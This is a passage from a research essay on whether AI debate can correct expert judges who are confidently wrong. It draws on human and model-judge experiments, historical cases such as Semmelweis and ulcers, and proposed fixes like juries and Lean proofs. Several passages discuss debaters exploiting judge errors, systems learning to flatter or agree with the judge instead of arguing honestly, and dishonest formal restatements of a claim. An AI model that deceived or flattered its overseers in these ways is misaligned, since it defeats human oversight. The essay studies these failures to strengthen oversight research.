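| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards whichever belief they had, true or false. Claude's drop in accuracy with the false belief could be due to chance, but GPT-5.2's is much harder to explain that way. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate with either belief. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most but was still wrong in four out of five debates.

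Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. It raised accuracy from 11% to 21% when Claude had the false belief, but lowered it from 92% to 75% when Claude had the true belief. Across both beliefs, accuracy fell from 51.5% to 48%. Half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer, and Claude seems to have deferred to some of them whichever side they were on, so the gain on false beliefs may not mean that consultancy is better at correcting a mistaken judge.

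These judges may have been acting out their assigned beliefs more than holding them. With no assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time, so it probably knew most of the answers it got wrong under instruction. The instructions also gave it conflicting goals, to keep to a perspective and to revise it for good reasons. A model that stays in character will look like a stubborn judge. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

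Smaller models had a more basic fault of favoring the argument they read first. Even with no assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, was right 68% of the time when the correct side's argument appeared first and 27% of the time when it appeared second. Training with such a judge would mainly reward whichever side went first.

In all of these debates, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), tested which side models prefer to defend. It measured the models' own opinions on subjective questions, then gave them judges whose personas tended to hold the opposite opinion. In both debate and consultancy, the models tended to prefer the side that suited the judge to their own, although they were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinion. Those questions had no correct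 answers, so the models weren't abandoning a correct answer to suit the judge. But a system with the same tendency on factual questions would leave a mistaken expert's belief unchallenged.

### Judges who trust the system

A judge can also start with a belief about the AI system itself. If she knows it is usually right, she may lean towards its answer before hearing any argument.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, questioned an OpenAI model and then revised their estimate. They knew the model was usually right. The researchers had arranged for its answer to be right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read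 an argument for each answer before questioning the model.

Seeing both arguments made no clear difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. The model alone scored 75%. On the questions the model got wrong, however, people who had seen both arguments did better than people who hadn't. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs repeating.

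The arguments seem to have made people defer less to the model. If a model is right three times in four on questions with two answers, its answer warrants a likelihood ratio of 3. On average, people who hadn't seen the arguments moved towards the model's answer as if the ratio were about 5, and people who had seen them moved as if it were about 2.9. Even so, the final probabilities of those who had seen the arguments had worse Brier scores. Recchia and colleagues think this is because people who hadn't seen the arguments trusted the model more, and the model was usually right.

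Participants gave the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had noticed contradictions in its answers or worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways. Such contradictions would be rarer in a more capable system, or in one that was lying competently.

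The team's main study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions from the same four fields. For each question, they gave a probability, read an answer from GPT-4, spent about 20 minutes researching it online and then gave a final probability. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, and GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

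When GPT-4's answer was wrong, people became more confident in it after reading it, and more confident still after researching it. Some explained that they had found nothing against it, and one wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Failing to find an objection is good evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one if the answer were wrong. Experts reviewed the lists of suggested points for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

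Neither study tested a full debate. Even the people who read arguments for both answers saw no rebuttals, and a good opponent might have raised the objections the freelancers missed. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the published version, acknowledges that the bias may not extend to stronger procedures or to expert judges, who would find the answers easier to evaluate.

The published version also proposes a harder test for oversight methods, comparing them with an adviser that defends the answer it thinks is right instead of one it has been assigned. Recchia and colleagues knew of no oversight method that had beaten such an adviser when the judges were people and the adviser was a leading model. The supersonic aircraft experiment suggests that this might be hard to do, because Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time when the researchers just asked it the questions, far more often than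 people who had judged a debate. Trusting the model's answer is no substitute for oversight, though, because it works only if the model is honest.

### Comparing the evidence

Rahman and colleagues collected 448 debate verdicts from 51 people, but several verdicts from one person give less information than the same number from different people. Carro and colleagues collected 92 verdicts from 92 people. Their design was cleaner because each person took part in only one procedure, but their groups are too small to show much about people with a particular starting belief. Recchia and colleagues' main study was large enough to detect an improvement of about 8 percentage points, so it is fairly good evidence that the research lists had no large benefit.

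The experiments differ even more in how strongly people believed the wrong answer. The freelancers mostly had no view about surgery or Lojban and relied on the model's reputation. Many of the people who doubted supersonic flight had probably never thought about it before. The COVID-19 sceptics may have held their general views for years, but some of the specific claims were probably new to them. None of these experiments singled out judges who put their chance of being wrong at one in a hundred, or who had defended their answer in public.

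Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers given by confident judges in the COVID-19 experiment. In the other experiment, it corrected about a third of the wrong answers given by people who held a false general belief. The similarity may be a coincidence, and we can't assume the figure would be the same for experts.

### The missing experiment with expert judges

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published debate experiment whose judges were experts confident of a wrong answer. One recent study did test experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians who assess skin conditions made 736 paired decisions with help from a language model. Their invitations didn't mention that the model's answers and citations were wrong on some questions. The physicians became more accurate but also relied on the model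 when it was wrong. The study shows the danger of believing an adviser too readily, but it doesn't show whether debate can overturn an expert's mistake, because no second system argued against the first.

Researchers have also had trouble finding good debaters. A team at New York University wanted to hold debates about code in front of judges who couldn't program, to create a large gap in expertise. *NYU code debates update postmortem* explains that the team dropped the project in that form after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers on easy questions. On harder questions, the models made too many mistakes on both sides. This is probably less of a problem with newer models. When Claude Opus 4.5 defended false statements in Carro and colleagues' debates, 35 of the 54 judges who had started with the wrong answer kept it.

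Finding enough confident mistakes is the harder task. Suppose researchers ask 100 statisticians 40 questions each from their own field. Every question has a surprising answer with a short, computer-checked proof. The statisticians give a probability and write down their reasons. If they are confident of all their answers and wrong about 5% of them, the researchers will have 200 confident mistakes.

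A few weeks later, the statisticians would judge debates about some of their own mistakes, mixed with debates about questions they had answered correctly with equal confidence. If every debate concerned a mistake, a judge who noticed this could score perfectly by always changing her answer, even if she understood none of the arguments. Ideally, mistakes would be as rare among the debates as they were among the original answers (5%), but then using all 200 would require 4,000 debates. Making one debate in four about a mistake would cut this to 800. But a judge who guessed this proportion should start out thinking she has a 25% chance of being wrong, rather than 5%, so she would be easier to persuade than an expert judge would be in practice.

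To see how much debate adds, other statisticians would read only the correct proof, or question a consultant who might be honest or dishonest. Another group would just answer the questions again, because people sometimes change their answers without hearing an argument.

The experimenters would report how many of the judges' confident mistakes each procedure corrected and how many of their confident right answers it overturned. With about 50 debates over confident mistakes, they would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correction rate of 30% from one of 50%, above which honesty becomes the better strategy for a debater. Distinguishing two procedures with those rates would take about 90 such debates for each. Judges who kept their original answer would also have to name the step they rejected.

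This experiment would still be easier for the honest side than the Monty Hall dispute was, because the statisticians could change their minds in private. Some of them could first defend their answers to colleagues under their own names, which would put them closer to Sachs's position.

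## Cases from science, mathematics and forecasting

Outside the laboratory, experts who were sure of a wrong answer have often encountered correct arguments against it, but the famous cases are a biased sample. Suppose experts in a field reject 1,000 surprising claims, and ten turn out to be true. Historians will write about the ten, and hardly anyone will remember the other 990. Truths that experts accepted within a week also tend to drop out of the record, because they make dull stories. Historical cases can therefore show how experts come to reject a correct argument and what changes their minds, but counting them is almost useless for estimating how often this happens.

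### Hand-washing in Vienna

In the 1840s, the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics that took new patients on alternate days. Medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second. Between 1841 and 1846, about 9.9% of mothers died in the first clinic and 3.4% in the second, mostly of childbed fever. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in the first clinic, ruled out the weather as the cause of the difference because it was the same for both clinics, and overcrowding because it was worse in the second.

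In March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the bodies of the dead mothers. The students went from autopsies to the delivery ward, and the midwives did no autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying particles from corpses on their hands. From May 1847 he made everyone in the first clinic wash in a chlorine solution. Here are the shares of mothers who died:

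| Year | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| 1847 (washing from May) | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

At the 1846 rate, the first clinic would have lost about 400 mothers in 1848. It lost 45.

The argument for handwashing was simple, and any maternity hospital could have tested it with a basin and a few months' records. Gustav Michaelis tried handwashing in Kiel and found that it worked. Most obstetricians were unconvinced, and some of their reasons were good. Carl Levy, who ran the maternity hospital in Copenhagen, objected in 1848 that death rates from childbed fever had always risen and fallen sharply, so a few good months proved little. He also doubted that a trace of matter too small to see could kill. There was no accepted explanation of how it might, because the germ theory of disease was still decades away.

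Semmelweis hurt his own case by leaving friends to announce his results and not publishing a full account until 1861. By then he was claiming that decaying organic matter caused every case of childbed fever, and he soon began calling his opponents murderers in open letters. His critics had reason to doubt his theory, but they could have adopted handwashing without accepting it. Obstetricians mostly argued about the theory and the benefits of handwashing together. He might have done better in a debate that made them rule separately on whether handwashing saved lives, since the figures supported that claim without any mechanism.

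### Bacteria and ulcers

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979. He and Barry Marshall, a doctor, then examined 100 patients and found the bacteria in all 13 who had an ulcer of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. They proposed that the infection, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, caused ulcers, which most specialists blamed on stomach acid. In 1983 the Australian society of gastroenterologists turned down Marshall's proposal for a conference talk. In 1984 he drank a culture of the bacteria to make his case.

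Specialists had reasons to doubt Marshall that popular accounts usually leave out. His experiment on himself gave him gastritis, an inflamed stomach, but not an ulcer. More than half of the patients in the original study carried the bacteria, including many without ulcers, so finding them in people who had ulcers didn't show which came first. Specialists also knew that acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, and that a pathologist who searched more than 1,000 stomach samples in 1954 had reported no such bacteria. In 1984 the argument was simple enough to follow, but no one had yet done the experiment that would settle it.

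Marshall and his colleagues published that experiment in 1988. They gave 100 patients with duodenal ulcers different combinations of drugs. Within a year, 21% of healed ulcers came back in patients whose infection had cleared, compared with 84% in patients whose infection persisted. Other groups then reported similar results. In February 1994, ten years after the main paper and six after the first good trial, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. The physician Kimball Atwood argued in *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (2004) that medicine had accepted the idea about as fast as the evidence justified.

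Ordinary medical practice took longer to change. According to the US Centers for Disease Control, only about 5% of ulcer patients were receiving antibiotics in 1995. Still, a judge who had heard Marshall debate a defender of the acid theory in 1984 could reasonably have ruled against him, because debaters can point out that a trial is missing but can't supply its result.

### Do fields wait for funerals?

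The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared what happened in their specialities with what happened in similar ones whose leading figures lived.

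After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the scientist's area, while people who had never worked with them published 8.6% more. The newcomers' additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Few of the dead scientists had been in a position to block rivals directly, for example as journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders simply didn't want to challenge a famous scientist.

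This is good evidence that eminent scientists affect who enters their field. It is weaker evidence that they reject correct arguments, because the study counted papers and citations and didn't assess whether the newcomers were right or the stars wrong. An 8.6% increase is also far too small to count as a revolution. David Hull and colleagues found in 1978 that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how soon British scientists accepted evolution, so many older scientists must have changed their minds.

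For debate, the outsiders' silence may matter more than the stars' stubbornness. If outsiders stayed away because they expected to lose, the stars never had to reject their arguments. Likewise, if AI systems learn not to contradict an expert judge, the judge will never have to reject their arguments.

### Forecasters who argued for months

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was meant to get people who disagreed about the future to persuade one another. From June to October 2022, 80 experts on various global risks and 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions, made forecasts alone and then argued about them in teams. The organisers paid participants for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy. The months of argument did little to bring the two groups together. At the end,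 the typical AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 0.38%.

One possible explanation was that they hadn't engaged with each other's best arguments. In 2023 some of the same researchers had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters, read and discuss the question for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics' change is what an argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would produce. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take an argument with a ratio of about 208.

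Nobody knows which side was right about 2100, so we can't call this a false rejection. But the tournament also asked about nearer events, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, scored those forecasts in 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
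| Best score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, the reading test used in debate experiments | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But the four results aren't independent. All of them would follow from AI improving faster than people expected, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. Across all the questions the institute could score, on AI and everything else, the two groups were about equally accurate. The more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the less accurate ones.

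Later forecasts made the same mistake. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, many from a newer panel that Todd had joined. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts did somewhat better. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, Todd had been more optimistic than most and predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI systems reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. Todd notes that this happened in September 2026. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

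With hindsight, the correct argument was simply that AI had recently begun to improve faster and would continue to do so. But the only way to check it was to wait. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. Superforecasters had a further reason to doubt the argument, because predictions of dramatic change usually fail and their good records came partly from knowing this. Mathematicians distrust proofs from strangers for the same kind of reason, but in this case it misled the superforecasters.

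### How fast can anyone multiply?

Mathematics should give the clearest cases, since proofs can be checked without waiting for a trial to finish or a forecast to come true. The multiplication method taught at school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so it takes about *n*² steps for two *n*-digit numbers. Mathematicians believed for millennia that no faster method existed, until a 23-year-old found one in 1960 (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*).

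Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, told a Moscow seminar that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers probably required on the order of *n*² steps. Soon afterwards, a student named Anatoly Karatsuba contradicted him with a short method that needs fewer. To multiply 23 by 14, the school method uses four small products, while Karatsuba's uses three. The first two are 2 × 1 = 2 and 3 × 4 = 12. The third multiplies the sums of the digits, (2 + 3) × (1 + 4) = 25. Subtracting the first two products from the third leaves 11, so the answer is 2 hundreds, 11 tens and 12 units, or 322. For long numbers the saving compounds, because the same method can be used again on each of the smaller products.

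Karatsuba found his method within a week. Kolmogorov accepted it, presented it at the next meeting and ended the seminar. He had believed there was no better method because nobody had found one in thousands of years, which was a decent reason at the time. Unlike Kolmogorov, Sachs had an argument of his own to give up.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the fastest possible method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n* log *n* steps, far fewer than *n*² when *n* is large. It took almost fifty years to find a method that fast, which Harvey and van der Hoeven describe in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. According to the French research agency CNRS's announcement, *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers*, the one remaining problem was to prove that no faster method exists.

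No such proof was possible, because there is an algorithm that needs slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. OpenAI published it on October 6, 2026, along with solutions to hundreds of other open problems. The saving is tiny, and in the first version the exponent of the logarithm fell only from 1 to 1 − 2⁻¹⁸², which starts with more than fifty nines after the decimal point.

### How mathematicians took the news

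David Harvey, who co-developed the *n* log *n* method, was as well placed as anyone to judge the new bound. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) calls it "utterly ridiculous" and says that experts widely believed the old bound to be optimal. He adds that most of the other astonishing results in the release were at least expected to be true, but this one was not. Two weeks after the release, he nevertheless held a "tentative belief that the main result is possibly correct".

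Harvey had tried to read the paper but soon gave up, so he reached his view without checking the proof. He relied partly on OpenAI's record of serious work. He also asked another company's model, Claude Fable 5.1, to explain the argument, didn't understand the explanation, and kept asking questions until parts of it made sense. And he reasoned that thousands of AI systems must have examined the paper by then, and that he would have heard if they had found a mistake. This last reason is weaker than it sounds, because models tend to miss the same mistakes. Harvey knew of no version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and said that one would greatly increase his confidence.

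The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was quicker, listing the multiplication algorithm among the release's treasures the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). He also noted that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, another of the problems solved, told him that its proof was impossible to read without help from AI. By late November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he presumed that any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic was correct unless he heard otherwise, because the companies had repeatedly backed up their results with Lean.

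Both men accepted the result because of who had produced it and how that person's earlier work had held up, though Harvey also had some explanation to go on. An unknown author would have had a harder time. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting online, quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read one of the papers. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

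Some caution was reasonable. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 within four days, and that only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The three withdrawn papers shared a sign error and had no Lean proofs, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena. Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is a very low rate, but hardly anyone had read most of the papers in the first weeks. Outsiders who have since improved the algorithm have also been cautious. In *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)*, 1337isnot1337 reports a much larger saving in the exponent than OpenAI's but labels it conditional on OpenAI's framework.

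The argument was far from simple, and people could check it only slowly, if at all. Experts who had been sure of the opposite still changed their minds within days or weeks. It is encouraging that mathematicians were willing to give up a belief, but this doesn't show that anything like debate works, because hardly anyone was persuaded by following the steps. If the same experts had trusted a less reliable system as much, they would have accepted its mistakes just as fast.

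The next surprising result met even less resistance. The number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices (grids of numbers) grows roughly as *n* to some fixed power. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that this power was 2, though he knew of no strong argument for it. On November 24 OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the result came with a partial machine-checked proof. On the same day OpenAI settled how many operations are needed to compute the Fourier transform, which every phone and MRI scanner uses. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes how a blogger rebuilt and rechecked the Lean proof of that result on a home computer within a day. The build took about four hours, and the blogger did not need to understand the mathematics.

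### What the cases say about how often experts are wrong

In most of these cases, the people who rejected the truth lacked evidence that no debater could have given them in time, such as the results of a drug trial or the benchmark scores of 2026. Semmelweis's case is closest to the situation that threatens debate, because he had a short argument and a test that any hospital could run, although his theory was partly wrong. The Monty Hall letters are a purer example. The small number of famous cases doesn't show that such cases are rare, since few people hear about a dispute if somebody like Kolmogorov concedes within a week, and there is no record of one if nobody ever listens to the person who is right.

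A better estimate would start from a list of questions chosen without regard to whether the experts were wrong. Medicine has something close to such a list. In *A Decade of Reversal*, Prasad and colleagues (2013) went through ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than what it had replaced, or worse. Researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, so the rate for all established practices is probably lower. The articles also don't record how sure doctors had been, or whether anyone had offered them a good argument beforehand.

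OpenAI's October release is another such list. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, 78 of which (21%) were counterexamples. The 21% doesn't measure how often mathematicians had been wrong, because a counterexample can refute a conjecture that few people believed, and a result can contradict experts without being a counterexample, as the multiplication algorithm did. Harvey's remark that most of the results were supposed to be true suggests that expert opinion usually held up. The problems the model solved may also differ from those it didn't solve.

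These cases lack a record of what experts believed, and how strongly, before the answer was known. The computer scientist William Gasarch has collected such records for one famous open problem, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In 2019, 88% of respondents to his poll expected the answer to be no. A similar poll on a few hundred other open questions would be easy to run, and AI systems are now settling such questions fast enough that the predictions could soon be checked against the answers.

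## Changes to the procedure that might help

Unlike Semmelweis and vos Savant, people who organise debates between AI systems can choose who judges the arguments and how. They can add judges, ignore verdicts from judges who are unsure, ask the judge to reason differently, or settle part of the question with a test. Researchers have tried most of these changes, but mainly on laypeople and AI models, and hardly ever on experts who were sure of a wrong answer.

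### More than one judge

Carro and colleagues, who ran the debates about supersonic aircraft, also had about 130 people judge a debate and then discuss it in small groups. The debate raised their accuracy from 52% to 63%, and the discussion left it at 62%. The researchers then used the verdicts of these people and of those who had judged alone to calculate how groups would have voted. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the voter's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest of any procedure the team tried with people.

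Most of this gain came from the debate rather than the voting. Individually, the same people improved from about 47% to 61% accuracy, and weighted voting ended only about four points higher. With around 70 groups, a difference that small could be due to chance. Before the debate, majority votes were slightly less accurate than individuals, as expected when more than half of the voters are wrong.

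Voting magnifies whatever most judges do. Suppose again that experts start out right on 95% of questions, and that the honest side wins 97% of debates on those questions and 30% on the rest. Suppose also that nine independent judges replace the single judge, each with the same chance of choosing the right side on a given question.

| Honest side's win rate | One judge | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
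| Experts start out right (95% of questions) | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Experts start out wrong (5%) | 30% | 10% |
| All questions | 93.7% | 95.5% |

Overall accuracy improves, but the honest side now wins only one in ten of the debates where the experts began with the wrong answer. A system that always defended the experts' answer would win 99.5% of its debates, four points more than an honest system. With one judge, the gap was two points. The extra judges therefore strengthen the incentive to agree with the experts. If another change first raised the honest side's chance of winning with each judge from 30% to 60%, the panel would raise it further, to 73%.

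Juries are more promising against mistakes that judges don't share. A debater who can choose among 100 claims, each of which a judge has a 1% chance of getting wrong, has a 63% chance of finding one to exploit. If three jurors decide by majority vote and their mistakes are independent, the debater needs a claim that at least two of them get wrong, and the chance that one exists is only 3%. Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose juries as a defence against judge hacking in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the argument is theoretical, and Voudouris and colleagues expect majority voting to preserve any bias most jurors share. The proposal doesn't settle how diverse a jury should be, how to use jurors' confidence, whether jurors should confer, or whether AI models should serve alongside people.

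AI models would be cheap jurors, but they tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones. They all chose the same label for 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they had access to the correct answers.

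Discussion among models can make this worse. Carro and colleagues gave some model judges a true general belief and others a false one, and had them confer after a debate. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models and given different personas. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 51% to 48%, though the drop could be due to chance. Judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer. In the panels of copies, 16.5% of minority judges with the right answer gave it up, while only 8.6% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. In the diverse panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. We can't tell whether the different models or the different personas explain the difference. Requiring panels of three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

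Small models gain even less from judging in groups. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had them mark answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions, with the correct answer provided. Majority voting raised accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, and discussion lowered it in every arrangement tested.

### Counting only the confident verdicts

Organisers could instead discard verdicts from judges who are unsure. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts of people who rated their confidence at 85 out of 100 or higher after the debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts, about 60, were left. With so few verdicts, the true accuracy could be from roughly 63% to 84%. To end up with the original number of verdicts, organisers would need nearly four times as many debates.

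A confidence threshold could backfire with an overconfident expert. The mathematician who initially gave a 5% chance that a lemma was false raised it to 70% after a good debate. Her verdict was right, but a rule requiring 85% confidence would discard it. If the debate had not changed her mind, she would have been about 95% sure of the wrong verdict, and the rule would have kept it.

Suppose experts are always less than 85% sure when a debate has reversed their first opinion, and more than 85% sure when it hasn't. In 1,000 debates with a single judge and the win rates in the table above, the rule would keep about 921 right verdicts and 35 wrong ones, raising accuracy from 94% to 96%. But on the 50 questions where the experts started out wrong, it would discard all 15 right verdicts and keep all 35 wrong ones. A system trained on the remaining verdicts would never earn a reward for correcting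 an expert.

Weighting votes by confidence has a similar weakness, since one expert who is 95% sure outvotes two colleagues who are each 45% sure. A safer procedure would test judges on questions whose answers the organisers know, and give less weight to those who are often confident but wrong. This would identify judges who are generally overconfident, but not a judge whose confidence is usually justified and who is wrong this time.

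### Getting the judge to think differently

Telling a judge to be fair probably won't help much, because she most likely thinks she already is. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible with telling them to consider the opposite possibility. The second instruction reduced bias more in both of their experiments, one on how people rate evidence on social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Lord and colleagues think many biases come from people failing to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs.

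A debate judge could ask at each step whether she would accept it if it led to the answer she prefers. Mahoney's reviewers noticed a real mistake much more often when they disliked the results, and asking this question might have reduced that difference.

The method has worked on experts, though against a different bias called *anchoring*, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, asked people, including experts in a realistic setting, to give reasons why the number was inappropriate, and this reduced the drift. But an anchor is a number supplied by someone else, so it should be easier to give up than an expert's own professional opinion.

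Recchia and colleagues drew on this research when they showed people an argument for each answer. This helped only on the questions the AI model got wrong. A debate already supplies arguments for both answers, so the instruction would add something only if it made the judge look for her own reasons. Recchia and colleagues also told half of their participants that they could earn a £6 bonus for questioning the model well. This made no detectable difference, so lack of effort may not have been the main problem.

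A checklist could make the judge apply the same tests to both sides. It might require her to name the step she rejects, restate the losing argument in words its author would accept, and say whether her objection would also defeat an argument she believes. Debate researchers don't seem to have tested one. In the nearest case, GPT-4 wrote a list of points for Recchia and colleagues' freelancers to look up, and it did not improve their accuracy. Someone other than the system under examination should probably write the list. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways, so a list of common human mistakes would be incomplete.

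If the judge writes down her own view before the debate, the honest side can address her actual reasons, and the organisers can see whether the debate changed her mind. But committing to an answer may make it harder to give up, as the bat-and-ball experiments suggest. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who gave their opinion before seeing the model's scored three points lower than those who gave it afterwards, which is a small loss compared with the benefit of learning what they thought. The judge could also share her reasons only with the debaters, so that she has no public position to defend.

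Organisers could also have one judge rule on a disputed step without knowing which answer it supports, and have another judge combine the rulings. Mahoney's reviewers were about as generous to a manuscript with no results as to one with welcome results, which suggests that hiding the conclusion might protect an unwelcome argument. This would not work for steps that reveal the conclusion, and an expert will often recognise which answer a step supports.

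Organisers can allow for a judge's errors when they interpret her verdicts, even if she can't stop making them. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal on an online forum, suggests modelling judges' systematic errors with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. In the syllogism experiment, people accepted 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 10% of invalid ones. If a judge has the same rates and half of the arguments she sees are valid, an argument she accepts has an 85% chance of being valid, and one she rejects still has a 33% chance. The organisers could therefore treat her acceptance as strong evidence and send her rejections for a second look. They would need many test arguments to estimate her rates, and those rates might not hold for arguments that a trained debater has designed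 to exploit her errors.

### Letting a test or a proof decide

Sachs could have found out that switching wins more often by playing the game 400 times, without judging anyone's reasoning. In a debate, the two sides could each predict the result of a simulation or experiment, and the judge would only have to see what happened. This suits a confident judge, because her prior has no effect on the result. Running the test takes time and money, and for many questions, such as what AI will be able to do in ten years, nobody can run it soon enough.

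For mathematics, the test can be a machine-checked proof, such as the Lean version that Harvey said would make him more confident in the new multiplication algorithm. The computer checks each step the same way, whatever the conclusion and however long the proof.

The judge must still accept that the statement the computer checked is the one she asked about. In the Monty Hall problem, a dishonest debater could write a formal version in which the host opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to show a goat. The computer would correctly certify that switching then wins half the time. The honest debater would offer a certified proof that switching wins two times in three when the host always avoids the car. A simulation could be wrong in the same way if it let the host choose at random and threw away the games in which he revealed the car.

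The dispute is now about which host the question describes. That is progress, because Sachs probably had no strong opinion about the host, and one sentence in the rules would settle it. But the risk that a theorem misstates the claim can still be large. Suppose the computer never makes a mistake, the honest side can always prove a true claim, and the dishonest side can get the judge to accept a misstated theorem for one false claim in 50. A certified proof then has a likelihood ratio of 50, which raises a judge's confidence in the claim from 1% to about 34%. If careful reading of the definitions cut the risk to one in 1,000, her confidence would rise to 91%. For a claim such as "this AI system is safe", most of the argument may be about the definition, and a proof would settle little of that argument.

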